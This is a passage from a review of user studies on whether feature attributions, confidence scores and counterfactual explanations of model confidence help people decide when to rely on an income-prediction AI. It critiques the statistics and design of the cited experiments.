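If the trouble with attributions is that they hide the model's uncertainty, showing them with confidence scores might combine the benefits of both. Papantonis and Belle argue that it does, because confidence scores are enough to improve decisions and explanations improve understanding. Their evidence that explanations improve understanding is good, but the comparison they cite for confidence scores is no evidence that the scores improved accuracy. People who saw the scores did significantly better than the AI's 75%, while people who saw only its answer did not. The two groups' average accuracies differed little, at 78.5% and 77.9%, and the lower ends of their intervals were 75.0% and 74.7%.

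The scores did affect how much people felt they relied on the AI. In the confidence group, people rated their reliance about 10% higher for the model's confident predictions than for its unconfident ones (p < .001). Neither the group with recall nor the group with SHAP charts showed this difference, although the SHAP group reported more trust in confident predictions (p = .016). Earlier results showed, however, that such ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. There were also too few initial disagreements to compare how selectively the groups switched.

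The recall figures may also have misled people. Papantonis and Belle treat them as showing how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer, but that is precision. The model correctly classified 91% of people below the threshold and, given its overall accuracy of 82%, must have correctly classified only about 53% of those above it. A participant would naturally conclude that the answer "above" is unreliable.

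In the experiment, however, half of the cases were people above the threshold. If the two rates held for these cases, 100 of them would include about 27 correct and 4 or 5 wrong predictions of "above", and about 46 correct and 23 wrong predictions of "below". "Above" would be right about 86% of the time and "below" only 66%. When participants were likely to be unsure and the model was confident, the recall group switched in 89% of disagreements if the AI's answer was "below" and 41% if it was "above". People who saw only the confidence score switched in 60% and 57%. These percentages come from few decisions, but the recall group seems to have used the additional information, and quite possibly followed the less reliable answer more often.

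Papantonis and Belle had no group that saw attributions without a confidence score. Their experiment therefore can't show which display is better alone, or whether a confidence score makes attributions more useful.

### Explanations at high and low confidence

Researchers can also look for a combined effect by testing whether explanations work differently when the model is confident. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments, one on loan applications and one on screening job candidates. All 242 people in the analysis saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw attributions for the individual case, and others saw explanations based on rules or on the model's general behaviour.

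When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times higher when its confidence was high (p < .001). They were also about 1.5 times higher with attributions than with the other explanations (p = .030). The advantage of attributions was about the same at both levels of confidence (p = .73), so neither kind of information seemed to strengthen the effect of the other.

But when the AI is right, the correct decision is to follow it, so attributions could produce this result by making people follow the AI more in general. To show that people became more selective, researchers would also need to find that attributions did not increase overreliance.

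Cau and Spano examined overreliance only for errors that the AI made with low confidence. They divided participants by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, 11% followed these errors when shown attributions, compared with 28% when shown the other explanations. The pattern reversed among people with a high need for cognition, at 24% with attributions and 17% with the other explanations.

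One would expect the opposite if attributions failed mainly because people don't make the effort to study them. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the attributions to justify the AI's wrong answer. The evidence is weak, since the analysis covers only 133 decisions and the p-value for the reversal is .041. The regression table also implies much higher rates of overreliance, between 62% and 81%, for what appears to be the job task alone, so the size of the effect is unclear.

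The reanalysis left out people who had seen confidence without an explanation, so it can't show whether attributions were better than the score alone. The original loan experiment by Cau and Spano included that group and another that saw Shapley contributions along with the score. As reported above, the attributions did not make people more accurate.

### Explaining the confidence score itself

Designers can explain the confidence score itself instead of placing reasons beside it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, do this by showing how the model's confidence would change if something about the person were different. In one example from the Adult data, the model predicts with 79% confidence that a married 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week has an income below $50,000. If the person were a manager, the prediction would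 stay the same but the confidence would fall to 65%.

These percentages use the usual scale from 50% to 100%. Le and colleagues use the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, which runs from 0% to 100%. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, give the formula:

U = |2*p* − 1|

A *p* of 79% therefore appears as a confidence of 58%, which someone used to the ordinary scale could mistake for near-total uncertainty.

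To find an alternative profile *x′* for a person *x*, the software minimises:

‖*x* − *x′*‖ + |U(*x′*) − T|

The first term measures how much the profile has changed, relative to how widely each attribute usually varies. The second term keeps the new confidence close to a target T. The software also requires the new confidence to be on the other side of T from the original, and the AI's answer to stay the same.

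This design addresses the problem of identical top reasons by linking each attribute to the model's confidence. In the 2022 example, the model predicts with 96% confidence that a divorced or widowed service worker aged 34 has an income below the threshold. If the person were married, the confidence would be only 72%. A reader can see that marital status affects the model's confidence without adding anything up. But because the prediction must stay the same, the display doesn't show how small a change would reverse it, which might be a clearer warning in a doubtful case.

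Le and colleagues tested the explanations with 90 people on the income data and another 90 on data about employees leaving a company. Participants saw three profiles and chose the one for which the model would be most confident. A control group saw only the profiles and the AI's answer. Another group also saw alternative profiles in a table, and a third saw a graph of how confidence varied with one attribute. Each participant answered ten questions, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one.

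In both tasks, people with either kind of explanation identified the most confident prediction more often than the control group and reported more trust in the model (p < .005). Understanding did not differ significantly between the table and the graph. On the income task, people with the graph reported more trust than people with the table, but the published effect size (r = 0.26) is too small to give the reported p < .001 with 60 people.

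The control group saw no confidence scores, while the explanations included them, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of explaining a score from the benefit of showing one. The questions were also close to what the explanations displayed. For instance, someone who had just seen that service work gave the highest confidence could pick the service worker. Nobody had to predict an income or decide whether to accept the AI's answer, so the experiment did not measure reliance or decision accuracy. Higher trust ratings would be a problem if people also trusted the model more when it was wrong.

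In their written reasons, most participants who answered correctly about a categorical attribute, such as occupation, matched the question to an example instead of describing a general pattern. Some people who saw the table refused to answer when the example profile differed from the ones in the question. Others, more often those who saw the graph, would not extend a trend beyond the values shown. They could have generalised safely, because the model was a logistic regression, in which a given change to one attribute shifts the log-odds by the same amount for everyone. People who prefer to look up an answer are also unlikely to add up eight bars and convert the total into a probability.

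Other researchers are explaining uncertainty in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty in fact-checking, and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check its verdicts. Such explanations may suit fact-checking better than income prediction, because a reader who learns that two pieces of evidence conflict can read both.

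### Which causes researchers have tested

The idea that people ignore attributions has been tested most clearly, and it failed the test. People who saw the charts could answer questions about the model that people without them could not. There is also some evidence against serious overload, although no study of the income task has varied only the number of bars.

Nobody has directly tested whether people fail to add up the bars. The thinking-aloud study makes it likely that they do, but it can't show that this is why attributions don't make them more selective. An experiment could teach a random half of the participants to add up the bars, then measure whether their switching depends more on the model's confidence than the other half's does.

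The other two explanations remain guesses supported by what a few people said. To test whether plausible top reasons mislead people, researchers would have to vary how plausible those reasons look while holding the model's confidence fixed. To test whether people lack the knowledge to find faults, they could teach some participants more about incomes before showing them attributions. But if most of the model's errors come with sensible reasons, that training would improve people's first guesses without helping them use the chart to find the errors.
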